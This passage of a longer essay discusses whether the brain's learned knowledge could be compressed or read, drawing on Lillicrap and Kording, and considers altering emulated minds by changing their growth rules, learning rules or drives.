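That list covers 86 trillion synapses. The genome has one bit for every 14,000 of them, so it can't specify them individually and can only supply rules for growing and changing them.

The ratio of 2.6 million compares the size of the synapse list with that of the genome, and it exaggerates how much of the brain comes from learning. Some of the synapse list must record accidents of growth, such as which of two equally suitable neighbours a branch reached first, and these details take up space even if they make no difference to the person. The genome's share is also smaller than 775 megabytes. Lillicrap and Kording point out that DNA is highly redundant and that most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably code for nothing specific to brains, although nobody knows how much the non-coding parts contribute.

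Still, 775 megabytes would fill about 860 books of 300 pages. Smigrodzki guessed that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might take as little as 9 kilobytes, or about three pages. If that is roughly right, those three pages describe changes to an animal that already had a working brain.

Even a short recipe can be hard to work out from its product. The network that multiplies modulo 113 follows a one-line rule, but it seemed unreadable until someone knew which number theory to apply. Reading the genome directly is no easier, because a gene affects the brain through years of growth and may act in many tissues. An emulation wouldn't help much with tracing those effects, since it would start from an adult brain and might not simulate growth.

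### Whether learned knowledge has a short description

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the learned part of a brain may have no short description. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, where any short list leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Researchers have had trouble shrinking networks trained on a standard collection of photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken versions aren't readable. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many unrelated facts about each one, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. People learn these facts from a complicated world and can't derive them from a principle.

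They also reject a popular comparison with physics. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well despite its enormous number of atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past. Each neuron, by contrast, may be unique and carry traces that go back to the animal's birth.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a strong case that no short description could cover everything a person knows. Their case is weaker against a short description of how the brain uses that knowledge. A telephone directory doesn't compress well, but one sentence can explain how to find a number in it. The lookup explanation behind rank-one edits to language models was a short description of this kind. It was accurate enough for researchers to change an answer, but not to predict what else would change. Enlarging someone's working memory would depend on how the brain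 holds items in mind, which might have a short description even if the items don't. Lillicrap and Kording also wrote before most of the work on features and circuits, and they accepted that a superhuman AI might one day understand what people can't.

### Changing the rules instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand an artificial network best through its architecture, objective and learning rule. They say that knowing these helps someone who wants to alter the network later far more than having its weights does. AI engineering practice supports this, since engineers who want a better model usually change the number of layers, the data, the objective or the learning rule, and train again. Lillicrap and Kording note that when engineers do look inside a network during training, they mostly plot the sizes of the activations and adjustments to check that learning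 hasn't stalled.

Evolution provides a precedent for the same approach in brains. Chen and Macosko describe how the cortex of human ancestors doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees within six million years, because the cells that produce neurons kept dividing and made more copies of an existing template. An engineer with a good model of brain development might therefore grow a mind with twice as much cortex, or with a learning rule that causes less forgetting, without reading any memories.

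But that engineer would be growing a new mind. The mind would start as an infant and need a simulated body and home, and people to raise it. Twenty years of growing up would take ten and a half weeks at a hundred times natural speed, but 2,400 years at the speed of Fudan University's 2024 simulation. A mistake in the rewards could do a lot of harm because, as Chen and Macosko warn, a capable learner whose reward system fits its surroundings badly will efficiently pursue the wrong goals. Their example is the human appetite for sugar, which no longer fits people's surroundings. Each attempt would also leave behind a person with some claim to go on living, so engineers couldn't simply discard failures as they do badly trained networks.

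None of this would improve an adult who already exists. Growing the same person's brain again from the same genome wouldn't bring the person back, since, as Mineault and colleagues note, identical twins can lead very different lives. Hanson suggests that a mind regrown from its evolved learning systems might be young again, but that wouldn't bring the person back either, because the young mind would have none of the old one's memories.

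An operator could instead change the learning rule of a running adult emulation. The person would wake up with the same memories, and only later learning would differ. If the new rule made synapses change faster, the person might pick up languages like a child, but new learning might also overwrite old memories more quickly. The change resembles fine-tuning an artificial network, which has side effects that are hard to foresee. Adding new cortex and letting the existing brain train it might be less disruptive, but nobody knows whether an adult brain could use it.

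A compromise would be to grow a new mind with a better design and train it to match the old one. Marblestone describes a related idea for AI, in which a network learns both to label pictures and to predict the activity in a person's brain when they see them. The brain data would push the network towards representing things as people do. An emulation could supply as much of this data as its operators wanted, for any situation they could invent. The new mind might then share the person's knowledge and habits more closely than one trained on behaviour alone, but it would still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Marblestone says there is no perfect proposal for transferring a brain in this way. The training would also leave the original person unchanged.

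The objective is the part of the design that operators could most plausibly change in a living adult. The steering regions consist of many distinct cell types that genes specify, so they should differ less between people than the cortex does. In rodents, researchers can already produce thirst, itch, nausea or the feeling of social isolation by stimulating particular groups of cells. Operators might weaken a craving or strengthen curiosity, and the person's own learning would then reshape their behavior over the following months. Operators could predict the direction of such a change better than its final result, which would depend on the person's later experiences.

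Changing a drive would alter what the person wants but leave their memories alone. Someone who woke up no longer lonely might stop calling old friends, and after a year might be a rather different person, even though the operators had changed only one drive. Making the same adult more intelligent would be harder, because it would require changing the learned part of the brain, which no one yet knows how to read.
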